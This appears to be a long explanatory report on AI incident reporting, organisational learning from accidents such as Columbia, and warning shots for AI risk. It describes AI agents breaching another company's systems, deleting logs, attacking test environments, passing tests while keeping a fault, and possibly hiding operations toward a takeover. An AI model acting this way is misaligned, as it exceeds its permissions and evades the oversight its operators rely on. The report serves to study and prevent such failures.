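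The agencies could publish this about three months after the breach partly because they had started earlier. In May, NIST had held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants, prompted by a 2025 federal plan, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). Work already under way also came out first in offshore drilling after Deepwater Horizon.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

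In September, the AI governance think tank GovAI published *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief that makes seven recommendations for binding rules in US states and the EU. The second column below matches each recommendation with a 2026 event it might have changed.

| Recommendation | Where it might have helped |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | Officials could have heard about OpenAI's alert of 27 June |
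| Cover training, testing and internal use | The main model in the Hugging Face breach was unreleased |
| Require independent investigations of serious cases | OpenAI set the dates that outside investigators could cover |
| Make it easier to trace an agent to its developer | Hugging Face announced the breach without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| Specify what data developers must keep | Most transcripts in the outside inquiry were slightly incomplete |
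| Test legal protection for early, candid reports | OpenAI finished investigating before it told Australia |
| Require plans for fixing failures, check them and share the lessons | OpenAI listed unfinished measures as "changes made" |

The first recommendation would probably produce the most information, but it is also the easiest to get wrong. If every blocked attempt to open a forbidden file counted as a near miss, a large developer might generate thousands of reports a day, and officials would stop reading them. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine less urgent reports and submit them periodically. A regulator could ask for a monthly count of minor near misses and a full account only when at most one safeguard was left.

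The third is more expensive and would affect fewer cases. But it would do the most to address the doubts about OpenAI's inquiry, because the company under investigation could no longer decide what the investigators could examine.

### Candid reports and legal liability

A useful incident report explains what failed, who knew about it and when. Hoefer points out that the same details could help a plaintiff, a regulator or a prosecutor. A company's lawyers may therefore advise it to write as little as possible.

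Suppose an incident would cost a company $50 million in legal claims if it became public, and outsiders have a 10% chance of discovering it. Reporting it costs $50 million, while keeping quiet costs $5 million on average. A fine for concealment would have to exceed $450 million to make silence more expensive than reporting. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation is far below that. The EU's maximum would be high enough for a company with a turnover of more than about $15 billion. If the law also halved the claims against companies that reported promptly, a fine of just over $200 million would be enough.

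A law that protects companies in this way, called a *safe harbour*, would encourage reports. It would also reduce an unfairness that Arnold and Llerena describe, where companies that volunteer information face more scrutiny than those that don't. Arnold and Llerena also warn that if a company must report only the problems it finds in its own risk assessments, it has a reason to assess less carefully.

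The argument against giving companies legal protection for reporting incidents is that the people harmed may bear the losses. If an AI agent destroys a hospital's records, the hospital should not lose its right to compensation because the developer reported the incident promptly. Aviation's reporting system gives limited protection to individual pilots, most of whom, unlike an AI developer, could not afford a long legal fight. A company might also report every incident to gain protection without changing anything afterward.

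It is also unclear how much liability these companies currently face. Fischer and Presta note that the main US computer crime law requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a system without authorisation, which is difficult to show when an agent acted by itself. Most of the reported break-ins also exposed no personal data. For minor incidents, companies may worry more about their reputation than about legal liability, and a safe harbour would do little to protect their reputation.

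The best compromise is probably to bar courts from using a company's incident report as evidence, much as US law bars NTSB reports from civil suits for damages, but still let victims sue using logs and witnesses. The company could lose this protection if it reported late, lied or failed to tell the people affected. GovAI recommends only a trial program, which makes sense because nobody has shown that AI companies respond to promises of protection the way aircraft pilots do.

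### Laws on chatbots and minors

Governments had responded to a different kind of AI incident before 2026. In October 2025, after parents sued Character.AI and OpenAI over their teenage sons' suicides, Newsom signed SB 243, which took effect on the same day as SB 53.

SB 243 covers "companion" chatbots, which people talk to as they would to a friend. Operators must have a procedure for handling talk of suicide, including referring the user to a crisis service. When they know a user is a minor, they must disclose that the chatbot is an AI and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for damages. Despite the deaths of children, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill on the day he signed SB 243. It would have kept children away from chatbots that might foreseeably encourage self-harm.

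A law passed a year after the first of these lawsuits. The deaths had identifiable victims, and the families could make familiar legal claims such as negligence. They also had much of the evidence, because the conversations were on their children's devices. By contrast, nearly all the evidence about why the agents breached Hugging Face was on OpenAI's computers. Reporting laws therefore matter more for control incidents than for chatbot deaths, which outsiders can discover and document themselves.

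The laws also differ in what companies must report. From July 2027, SB 243 requires operators to report each year how often they referred users to a crisis service. That figure includes many cases that ended safely, so it can reveal a problem before anyone dies. However, it will also rise if a company gets better at detecting distress. SB 53 requires almost no comparable reporting. It would probably not cover a chatbot-related suicide either, since one death is not a catastrophe under the law and the developer may not have lost control of the model.

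### Hazards that gained little

Control incidents have gained priority since July. So has recursive self-improvement, although the Hugging Face breach offered little direct evidence about it. People who were already worried about it had proposals ready, and legislators were suddenly willing to consider them. AB 1 would treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk.

Hazards that harm people gradually, such as discrimination by automated systems, false information and overreliance on AI, seem to have gained the least priority. All three were on the policy agenda well before 2026. Newsom's September order mentions civil rights and privacy only in its list of what the state had already done. The federal guidance covers these three hazards only if an agent also breaches its operator's limits. Yet the experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues thought false information had a substantial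 chance of causing a catastrophe within five years.

A person who loses a job offer because of a biased hiring system may never find out, so there is no sudden event for anyone to report. The EU's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of fundamental-rights law, but someone has to notice a breach before it can be reported.

The theft of model weights has also gained less priority than its possible consequences would justify. Companies and governments worried about it long before the summer, and Arnold and Llerena want it to be reportable even when nobody has been hurt. OpenAI's proposed amendment was about what models do to other organisations, not about theft of the models.

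New rules only roughly indicate a hazard's priority, because a hazard can gain staff and money without a new law or lose them without an announcement. To find out what other work the response to the breach has displaced, a legislator could ask each agency how many people now work on control incidents and what those people were doing in June.

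## Making lessons last and checking that they worked

After NASA lost the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, it hired more safety staff, gave them higher status and strengthened its procedures, according to UT Austin News' *On Challenger Anniversary We Need to Remember Lessons* (2016). In 2003 it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after managers had again grown used to a fault that the design did not allow. New staff and rules may reduce a risk for a while, but somebody has to check whether they did, and keep checking in case the effect wears off.

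### Do organisations become safer after accidents?

Researchers have tried to answer this in industries where failures are common enough to count. Haunschild and Sullivan's *Learning from Complexity* (2002) examined 1,346 accidents and incidents at 310 US airlines between 1983 and 1997. Airlines that had more of them later had fewer, after adjusting for size, age, profits and other differences, but the effect was small. Five extra events in one year went with about 0.2 fewer per 100,000 departures the next year, compared with an average of about 4.

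The variety of causes seemed to matter more. Haunschild and Sullivan sorted causes into 23 categories, such as pilot error and poor maintenance. Airlines whose recent events had causes one standard deviation more varied than usual had about 1.7 fewer events per 100,000 departures. An airline executive described how this can happen. One of the company's pilots had an accident after deciding to take off without de-icing, and within a year a maintenance crew forgot to refit covers on two engines, which then lost their oil in flight. The two events looked unrelated until the airline noticed that everyone involved had been hurrying to leave on time.

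By contrast, airlines that repeatedly had problems with the same cause did not generally get better at preventing it, except in accidents with only one cause. Eastern Air Lines, which had 12 oil leaks, would have fitted that pattern. The largest airlines were also an exception, since they seemed to learn from the whole industry's experience and not from the variety in their own.

Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, studied more than 4,600 rocket launches in nine countries from 1957 to 2004. Rocket launches fail far more often than flights, and 426 of these failed. Organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later, but they learned little from successes. Madsen and Desai also estimated that after a year, organisations kept 89% of what they had learned from failures but only 34% of what they had learned from successes, according to strategy+business' *Making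 the Most of Failure*.

If the loss continued at the same rate, with 89% kept each year, only about half would be left after six years and 14% after 17, the time between Challenger and Columbia. These percentages describe how much past failures help to predict later launches, not what the engineers remembered, which nobody measured.

A third study, *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler, 2015), looked at how organizations swing between safety and other goals. It developed its theory from the two shuttle accidents and tested it on 146 drug companies. Between 1997 and 2004, 48 of these companies had a serious error, such as having to withdraw a drug for safety reasons. Afterwards, those 48 applied for significantly fewer patents, tested their drugs more and published more articles on new clinical trials. The extra caution then declined,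 according to UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016).

Patents and trials show where a company directs its effort, not whether its drugs became safer. Some of the decline may have been sensible, because a company that has found and fixed a problem can stop looking for it. But the researchers attribute the forgetting partly to staff turnover, reorganisations, new executives and pressure from investors, none of which makes a drug safer.

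### Learning or luck

An organisation usually changes its practices after a bad year, and a bad year is often partly bad luck. The next year is then likely to be better whatever the organisation does, an effect called *regression to the mean*.

Suppose a company has 100 identical plants where incidents happen at random, averaging two a year at each plant. In a typical year, about five plants will have five or more. If the company sends safety inspectors to those five, incidents there will probably fall by about 60% the following year, back to an average of two each, even if the inspectors do nothing.

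Haunschild and Sullivan considered whether a return to the average could explain one of their results, that single-cause accidents became rarer after they had recurred. They argued that it would have reduced repeated accidents of every kind, which didn't happen. That is a reasonable defence of one result, but this kind of research has a more general problem.

Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, generated random data in which every attempt had a 1% chance of failing, so the data contained no learning. A standard method, which predicts each result from the number of earlier successes and failures, still produced strong evidence of learning from failure.

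The reason is easier to see if the attempts are split after each failure, so that every stretch is a run of successes followed by one failure. The statistical method therefore makes failure appear more likely as successes accumulate, and less likely again after each failure. As a result, random data can look like data from an organisation that grows complacent, has an accident and learns from it.

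Bennett and Snyder list both the airline study and the launch study among those that used similar methods. They don't claim to refute either, because each study differs from the standard method in ways that might reduce the problem. The airline result about varied causes comes from a different measure, so the criticism applies to it less directly. However, airlines with more accidents also tended to have more varied accidents.

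Bennett and Snyder then tried a better test on nearly 112,000 liver transplants in the United States. They checked whether a patient's death within a day of surgery made the next patient at the same hospital safer. Instead, the next patient's chance of dying within a day was about 0.7 percentage points higher, when the usual chance was about 1%. Perhaps the same staff shortage or faulty equipment affected both patients. A single death also gives hospitals much less reason to change than a disaster that investigators study for months, so hospitals that don't learn from one death could still learn from a disaster.

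The most convincing way to separate a safety measure's effect from luck is to choose at random who gets it. California had randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection, and in 2012 David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared them with similar workplaces that could have been selected but weren't. The inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries. A company that can't introduce a new safeguard everywhere at once can similarly draw lots to decide which teams get it first. It should not draw lots for a cheap repair to a known and deadly fault, because every team needs that repair immediately.

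### Columbia

Foam insulation covered the shuttle's large fuel tank. The original design required that nothing fall off the tank and hit the shuttle, but foam came off on most flights, and each time the shuttle landed safely. Managers came to treat the damage as a maintenance job between flights.

In October 2002 a piece of foam dented one of the booster rockets on Atlantis. There was little follow-up because the mission had succeeded, according to University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010). Managers asked for a study of the cause, but two more shuttles launched before anyone finished it. The second was Columbia, which launched on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds into the flight, foam hit its left wing.

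Engineers saw the strike on film the next day and tried three times to get images of the wing in orbit. Managers did not pursue the requests, so the engineers had to estimate the damage with a computer model based on tests with pieces of foam hundreds of times smaller than the one that hit the wing. On 1 February, as Columbia returned to Earth, hot gas entered the wing through the damaged part and the shuttle broke apart, killing all seven people aboard.

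The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared the Columbia and Challenger disasters at length. Many of its findings were about issues the Challenger commission had already made recommendations on.

| Subject | Challenger commission's recommendation, 1986 | Columbia board's finding, 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Known faults | Review every part whose failure could destroy the shuttle | Managers had accepted foam strikes as routine |
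| Schedule | Fly only as often as resources allow | Managers were under pressure to deliver a space station part by February 2004 |
| Safety staff | Set up a safety office independent of the shuttle programme | The office existed, but much of the safety work depended on the programme's money |
| Dissent | Stop managers from keeping problems to themselves, and record key meetings | Engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger, without the images they needed to do so |

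People often call Columbia a case of forgetting, and that seems fair for the schedule and the foam. But NASA never gave its safety staff the independence that the commission had asked for, so it could not have forgotten that lesson. Training and reminders can help people remember a rule, but they are little use if the organisation never adopted it.

The shuttle's 87 safe flights between the Challenger and Columbia accidents made it difficult to see that anything was wrong. If the chance of disaster had still been 1 in 25 per flight, as the record up to Challenger suggested, the chance of 87 safe flights in a row would have been only 3%. NASA therefore had good evidence that the shuttle had become safer. But if the chance of disaster was 1 in 100 per flight, which is still very high, the chance of 87 safe flights in a row was 42%.

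The board made 29 recommendations and wanted NASA to carry out 15 of them before the shuttle flew again. In June 2005, an outside group concluded that NASA had fully met 12 of the 15. One of the other three was to stop the tank from shedding dangerous debris. The group had no power to delay the launch, and NASA launched Discovery in July anyway. A piece of foam weighing almost a pound came off the tank but missed the shuttle, and NASA waited another year before the next flight.

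### Tools for keeping a lesson

The NTSB cannot order anyone to follow its recommendations, so it tracks them publicly. It addresses each one to a named organisation. If that is the US Department of Transportation, the law requires a written reply within 90 days. The NTSB then publishes whether it considers the response acceptable, and keeps the recommendation open until the organisation acts or the NTSB gives up.

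The agency has long reported that recipients adopt about four in five of its recommendations. That is impressive for a body that cannot compel anyone, but the rate does not measure how quickly recipients act. After two commuter trains collided in Connecticut in 1969, the NTSB recommended automatic controls that could stop a train when its driver made a mistake. Congress did not require them on main lines until 2008, after a crash in California killed 25 people, and railways finished installing them in December 2020. A recommendation that takes 50 years can still count as adopted. The rate also counts a minor change to a manual the same as a new braking system.

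Inside an organisation, recommendations can also be weakened before anyone starts tracking them. In the nuclear plants that Carroll studied, managers sometimes watered down an investigation team's recommendations or merged them into other work before signing the report. An organisation that tracks only the final version could report that it had completed every recommendation. Keeping the team's first draft alongside the final version would show what managers had removed and why.

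Even a completed change may not work. Carroll describes a heater fire at a chemical plant. The maintenance department had changed how it cleaned carbon deposits out of the heater's tubes but never checked that the new method worked. It didn't, and the leftover deposits contributed to the fire. Each recommendation should therefore have two dates, one for making the change and a later one for checking its effect.

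A second tool is to write the reason for each rule beside it. "No internet access during hacking tests" looks like an inconvenience to an engineer who joins an AI company in 2029. If the entry adds that agents used such access to break into another company in July 2026, the engineer can ask whether that could still happen. Sometimes it couldn't, and the company can drop the rule. Without the reason, staff must either keep a rule they don't understand or remove one that may still matter.

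Drills help with lessons that depend on people acting quickly. The Columbia board found that mission managers needed more practice at handling emergencies in orbit, and recommended exercises for them. OpenAI could test its 30-minute rule for severe alerts by sending on-call staff a realistic alert without warning and timing their response. Drills also partly replace the experience of failure that a safe organisation lacks. *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on “Serious” Errors* describes a computer simulation by Liu and Triantis in which firms that concentrated on safety had fewer errors and so learned less from failure. The simulation used no new data, but the mechanism is plausible.

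The last tool is a test that recreates the original failure. Many people at NASA doubted that light foam could break the hard edge of a shuttle's wing. In July 2003 the Columbia board had a piece of foam fired at a real wing panel at about 530 miles per hour, and it made a hole roughly 16 inches across. The test settled the argument better than further analysis could have. NASA could have run it years earlier for a tiny fraction of the cost of a shuttle.

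### Turning an AI incident into a standing test

AI developers can recreate failures much more easily. A developer can turn the earlier case of the deleted logs into a test by rebuilding the situation, including the nearly full disk, with invented data in place of the customer's, and running the original model 200 times. If the model deletes the logs in 30 runs, the test reproduces the fault. If it never deletes them, the test is missing a condition that contributed to the original failure, and later models could pass for the same reason.

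Once the developer has a test that the old model fails, it can run the test on the corrected model and on every new model before release. But a model can pass the test while still having the underlying fault.

The simplest reason is luck. A model that still deletes its logs in 2% of runs has a 36% chance of getting through 50 runs without doing so. Over 150 runs, that chance falls to about 5%.

The model may also have learned to avoid only the specific behaviour it was penalised for. If the developer trains it on scenarios with full disks and penalises it for deleting logs, it may learn to leave log files alone when a disk is full, but it might still switch off logging to save time, which also leaves no record. To check for this, the developer can write several dozen variations of the incident and keep half of them out of training. If the model misbehaves in 1% of runs on the variations it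 trained on and in 12% on the others, the 12% is the better guide to how it will behave with customers.

A model may also pass a test because invented data makes the test recognizable, so developers should make the data as realistic as privacy allows and compare the test results with how agents behave in real use.

Finally, the agent may have passed the test only because of another safeguard. If new file permissions prevent the agent from deleting logs, the logs will survive even if it tries to delete them in every run. The developer should count attempted deletions as well as successful ones, and run the test with and without the permissions. Otherwise the fault will reappear when someone changes the permissions for an unrelated reason.

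Sharing tests between companies would let one company's incident protect another's customers. But a published test can end up in later models' training data, which makes the test easier to pass. A company could keep its exact test private and publish a description of the failure, which others could use to write their own tests.

The Agent Incident Registry is subtitled *Toward Preventing Repeated AI Agent Failures*, but Kumar and colleagues do not count how often failures repeat, which would be difficult to do from public information. For 390 of the 487 records, it is unclear from the sources whether a safeguard worked or failed, so the registry can't show which fixes were effective. Kumar and colleagues, whose employer sells security products for agents, recommend it mainly as a source of test cases.

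Of the registry's 92 failures without an attacker, 87 caused real harm. Kumar and colleagues suggest testing for such failures by varying the agent's workload, its permissions, the state of the system and what happens when the agent has to recover from an error. The full-disk test is one example. If developers also published which fix they made after each incident, researchers could begin to count how often the same failure returned.

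### Signs that a change has faded

Serious incidents are usually too rare to show whether a change is still working. A company that averages four a year would have two or fewer in about a quarter of years by chance alone. Other measures can change sooner than the number of serious incidents.

| Measure | Sign of fading | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken to stop a run in a surprise drill | It gets longer | The drill was harder |
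| Exceptions to the rule | More each quarter | The rule no longer fits the work |
| Overdue safety actions | Deadlines move past the next launch | The problem was harder than expected |
| Dismissed alerts, when someone outside the team rechecks a sample | More turn out to be real | A new kind of alert confuses staff |
| Near-miss reports per task | Fewer, with the same monitoring | Agents are making fewer mistakes |
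| Failures on test variations kept out of training | More with each new model | The new variations are harder |
| Staff and money for the hazard | Both shrink without a recorded decision | Better tools do the same work |

Any one of these indicators can worsen for an innocent reason and proves little by itself, but several worsening together are harder to explain. NASA could have seen at least two before Columbia's last flight, since managers were accepting foam strikes that the design did not allow and the study of the Atlantis strike was still unfinished.

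The company needs to record each measure when it makes the change, so that it has a baseline for later figures. It should also decide then what result would reopen the matter, such as a drill in which staff take more than 30 minutes to stop a run. Turnover, reorganisations and new executives are among the causes of forgetting that the drug company researchers identified. A review within a month of any of these would be harder to schedule than an annual one, but it would come when the lesson is most at risk. A new executive would also learn why the rule exists before anyone asks for an exception to it.

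## Setting priorities for harms that allow no second chance

NASA lost two space shuttles, but each time it had more than two years to study what went wrong before the next launch. Some researchers worry that advanced AI could cause a harm that leaves nobody to study it, such as human extinction, or one that nobody can reverse, such as AI systems taking lasting control of governments and armies. An organisation that waits for an accident before prioritising such a hazard would act too late.

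### Why learning from incidents might fail

People can correct the problem that caused an accident only if some of them survive with the power to change things and enough time to do so. Extinction rules this out. A loss of control that unfolded over ten years might not, because people could notice in the third year and reverse it. But they might not recognise what was happening by then, and even if they did, hospitals, banks and armies might already depend on the systems they wanted to switch off.

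The argument also assumes that AI could cause harm on this scale. Sceptics argue that AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs, and that no incident so far has come close to being irreversible. High estimates of the chance of catastrophe don't resolve this disagreement. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, a catastrophe could mean a million deaths, which would leave more than 99.9% of humanity alive to respond.

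Supporters answer that preventing an irreversible harm can deserve money even if the harm is unlikely, because the loss would be so large. But as with the tsunami estimate at Fukushima, the same argument applies to many other hazards, so an organisation also needs some evidence that the harm could happen in a particular way, such as a test in which a model gets past the safeguards meant to prevent it.

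Finally, smaller incidents give enough warning in most industries, but the argument assumes they won't. In the chemical plant described earlier, failed shutdowns lead to 49 near misses for every accident, so there is a 98% chance that a near miss comes first. If one in ten shutdown failures also disables the relief valve, that chance falls to about 88%. If the hazard is an AI agent that can tell which safeguards are working and acts only when all of them are down, there might be no near misses at all.

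Real agents may not be so patient. The first one to try something drastic will probably have overestimated its chances, so it is likely to fail visibly. But if companies penalise the attempts they catch, they could end up with agents whose attempts go undetected.

Without such precursors, experience can only lower the estimated risk of a catastrophe that leaves no survivors. Under Bayesian updating, each year without a catastrophe lowers the estimate a little. If the estimate for an ordinary accident falls too far, an accident will eventually correct it. A catastrophe without survivors leaves nobody to revise the estimate, so only precursors can correct it.

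### The dispute over warning shots

A *warning shot* is an AI incident serious enough to show that a larger danger is real, but small enough to recover from. People disagree about whether a clear one will come before an irreversible harm, and about whether anyone would act on it.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that no sign would be clear enough. He starts with a 1968 experiment in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Of the students who were alone, 75% responded, compared with only 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. Yudkowsky concludes that people hold back mainly because they fear looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but it removes the fear of looking foolish because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it.

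He thinks there would be no such alarm for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, because experts could dispute every sign that it was coming. Even people close to a technology can misjudge how soon it will arrive. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew.

Yudkowsky's essay was about how near AGI was, but people can argue about an accident in much the same way, since a company can often blame an odd test or a badly configured server. One reader of the essay pointed out that people respond to fire alarms partly because they have practised since childhood. So it may be possible to build an alarm for AI by agreeing beforehand what everyone will do when a particular sign appears.

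Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares doubts that even an unmistakable warning would change much. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), he treats the COVID-19 pandemic as a test. It killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, yet governments did not agree to ban experiments that make viruses more dangerous, even though only a few researchers had a stake in them. AI has far more money behind it and its danger is less obvious, so Soares expects governments to do even worse.

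Several readers replied that the pandemic is only one case. The US government took strong action after September 11. Governments also dealt with the Y2K bug, which threatened to make computers misread dates in 2000, before it caused a disaster. Another reader thought a warning might lead AI companies to slow down even if governments did nothing.

In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares add that people could learn the wrong lesson from a warning. An AI system that leaves people able to respond is almost certainly much weaker than one that could overpower them. If a terrorist used such a system to make a virus, AI companies could argue that the world needed better AI to defend itself. Engineers traced the fire that killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967 to its probable cause, damaged wiring near a leaky cooling line. Nobody can explain an AI system's behaviour in that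 much detail, so people might not know what to fix even after a clear warning.

Yudkowsky and Soares think warnings can still be useful. After September 11, the United States invaded Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to invade and now had an excuse. People who want strict limits on AI could likewise use a minor disaster if they had prepared for one. This argument resembles Kingdon's account of policy windows.

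OpenAI has been more hopeful. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from 2023, argued that releasing weaker systems first would reduce the number of situations in which people have only "one shot to get it right" and let institutions learn while the stakes were fairly low. *How we think about safety and alignment*, from 2025, explains that this plan assumes AI improves gradually, so that each system is good practice for the next. If AI instead improves in one sudden leap, experience with today's systems is much less useful, and developers have to treat those systems with more caution than they seem to need.

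The plan therefore works only if small failures come first and resemble the large ones. OpenAI said in 2023 that it would change course if the dangers of release began to outweigh the benefits, but it did not say what evidence would show this.

In August 2026 Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach, argued that it might be the last clear warning. The agents had made little effort to hide from people, though she thought they could have hidden. She warned that later agents might hide better and that companies might play down what they found. She thought agents would probably be able to set up a lasting hidden operation inside an AI company within six months, and that such an operation could eventually grow into a takeover. Her forecast will be hard to check, because failing to find a hidden operation would not show that none exists.

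### What the events of 2026 support

The response to the breach partly supports Soares's critics. Within a week of OpenAI's disclosure, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to develop ways to deliberately pace AI development, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*. OpenAI paused some of its training, much as one of Soares's readers had imagined. In a September poll, half of Americans were concerned that AI would end the human race, though that figure alone doesn't show how many were worried before July.

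Soares could point to how little the companies gave up. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed some work, then added, "But neither is stopping." More than 100 companies signed a pledge on defence against AI-driven cyberattacks, but it contained no binding commitments.

Yudkowsky was right that people would argue about the signs. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* contends that people ignored nearly all of the many such warnings in the nine months before the breach. In one, a Chinese state hacking group used an AI agent to do 80 to 90% of the work in several successful operations. After the breach, Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* found few people ready to acknowledge what the breach implied.

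But competition now looks like a larger obstacle to acting than the fear of looking foolish that he described. On 3 September, six weeks after disclosing the breach, OpenAI released its Astra model and welcomed the public to the "AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). An announcement like that from a leading company should have removed much of the fear.

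The evidence on gradual release is mixed. Agents failed in a recoverable way before more capable ones existed, and OpenAI used the failure to improve its safeguards. But OpenAI had never released the model mainly responsible, so the warning didn't come from gradual release to the public.

*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, an analysis from mid-2026, lists conditions that a warning shot must meet to be effective. Among other things, it has to come early enough, happen suddenly, surprise people and make a strong impression. People also have to blame AI for it and turn against further development. The analysis concludes that quite possibly no event will meet all the conditions. A pandemic that someone created with AI would make a strong impression, for example, but investigators might never prove that AI had helped, and many people would want more AI to fight the next one. In the Hugging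 Face breach, AI was clearly responsible, but nobody was hurt, so the breach was easier to ignore.

### Acting without an accident

An organisation that can't wait for experience can try to simulate it. In *Sequentially Simulated Outcomes* (2011), Robin Hogarth and Emre Soyer gave people seven well-known probability problems, such as the chance that two people in a group share a birthday. People often get these wrong from a written description. When participants could also use a simulator that showed one random outcome after another, even those with little statistical training gave accurate answers, and many preferred the simulator to the description. A second experiment, on investment decisions, had similar results.

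A manager who reads that a plant has a 1-in-100 chance of disaster each year could simulate many 30-year careers there. About one in four would include a disaster, which might counteract the reassurance of a quiet career. Seven runs would be too few, because they would show no disaster about 12% of the time. Someone also has to supply the yearly probability, which a simulator can make easier to grasp but not more accurate. Nobody has a reliable figure for an AI takeover, so it would be more honest to let managers try several estimates.

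An organization can rehearse a disaster without estimating how likely it is. Between January and August 2019, the US health department ran an exercise called Crimson Contagion, in which an imaginary influenza virus from China killed 586,000 Americans. Officials discovered confusion over who was in charge and doubted that the country could make enough protective equipment. Nobody fixed these problems in time, and both recurred in the COVID-19 pandemic a few months later. An AI company that rehearses losing control of an agent should therefore set aside money, before the exercise starts, to fix the problems it reveals.

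The *premortem*, a method popularised by the psychologist Gary Klein, takes less effort. Before a project begins, the team imagines that it has failed badly, and each member writes down why. This lets people who would hesitate to criticise the plan do so as part of the task. Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington found in 1989 that people came up with more reasons for an event when they treated it as certain instead of possible. More reasons aren't necessarily better ones, though, and a premortem can't reveal a failure that nobody on the team can imagine.

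Staged tests provide evidence about the AI system itself. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test based on the Hugging Face breach, in which models had a very hard task and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. An earlier model, without its usual safeguards, took that chance in more than half of the tests, while Astra never did. This is good evidence that Astra avoids such attacks under those conditions. But OpenAI knew what to test because the breach had already happened. For a harm that allows no second chance, testers have to work out for themselves which situations might lead a model to cause it.

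### Limits that trigger a pause

A company can also decide in advance which test results will make it stop. OpenAI first published such limits in December 2023, well before its models came near them. On 7 August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The company paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety.

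So a limit OpenAI had written years earlier affected its work on a model that had not caused an accident. But the announcement came less than three weeks after the company disclosed the breach, and nobody can tell whether OpenAI would have followed the limit without a recent breach. The interruption was also short. OpenAI restarted its largest paused training run on 28 August and released Astra six days later.

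Anthropic's policy had implied since 2023 that it would pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptably low, but it dropped that commitment in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) explained that its limits were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before the studies finished. Anthropic added safeguards as a precaution, but evidence this unclear was unlikely to persuade other companies or governments to act.

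Another reason Anthropic gave, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, was that it would fall behind less careful rivals if it paused alone. A limit that triggers an expensive response also gives a company a reason not to admit it has reached that limit. Williams and Freund think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, but they still prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. A company would probably stick to a limit more reliably if outsiders judged whether a model had reached it and rivals had to follow it too.

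### Asilomar

Biologists once postponed some promising research before it had hurt anyone. In the early 1970s they learned to combine DNA from different species. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues warned that the bacteria might escape and spread. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists publicly asked researchers everywhere to put off the most worrying experiments, and as far as anyone knows, everyone complied.

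In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide what should replace the moratorium. They agreed to match precautions to the estimated danger. Most experiments could go ahead, but riskier ones required more secure laboratories or weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory, and a few had to wait. The US National Institutes of Health issued detailed rules along these lines in 1976. Researchers then tested the danger directly by exposing mice to bacteria that carried DNA from a mouse tumour virus, and found little risk. The institutes began relaxing the rules within three years.

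Some critics think the scientists were too cautious. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later regretted it and considered the rules a waste of effort. Because of the rules, a Harvard team that wanted to make human insulin in bacteria in 1978 had to travel to a high-security laboratory in England to try it.

Others object that scientists were judging the danger of their own work. The organisers left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda, and the public had little say until places such as Cambridge, Massachusetts, held their own hearings.

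Asilomar shows that researchers can pause their work before an accident happens, but pausing was easier for them than it would be for AI researchers. The moratorium lasted only about seven months, and few of the scientists had a commercial stake in the work. Berg wrote in 2008 that most of them had worked for public institutions and could speak freely, which was no longer true of the field.

### How much evidence is enough

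The outbreak feared at Asilomar never happened, so it is hard to say whether the precautions prevented anything. Similarly, in 2019 OpenAI at first withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early text-generating model, because it feared misuse. The company now calls this "outsized caution". Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, accused it of rewriting history, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ex-policy lead Brundage accuses the company of rewriting its AI safety* (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reports that he argued OpenAI had released GPT-2 gradually, consistent with its later approach. Calling the caution a mistake because little harm followed would be outcome bias.

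Even reasonable caution takes considerable time and resources. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported "great cost and delays" from the company's new security rules, and estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers. Delay can also do harm that allows no second chance, because people may die waiting for a treatment that AI would have helped to find.

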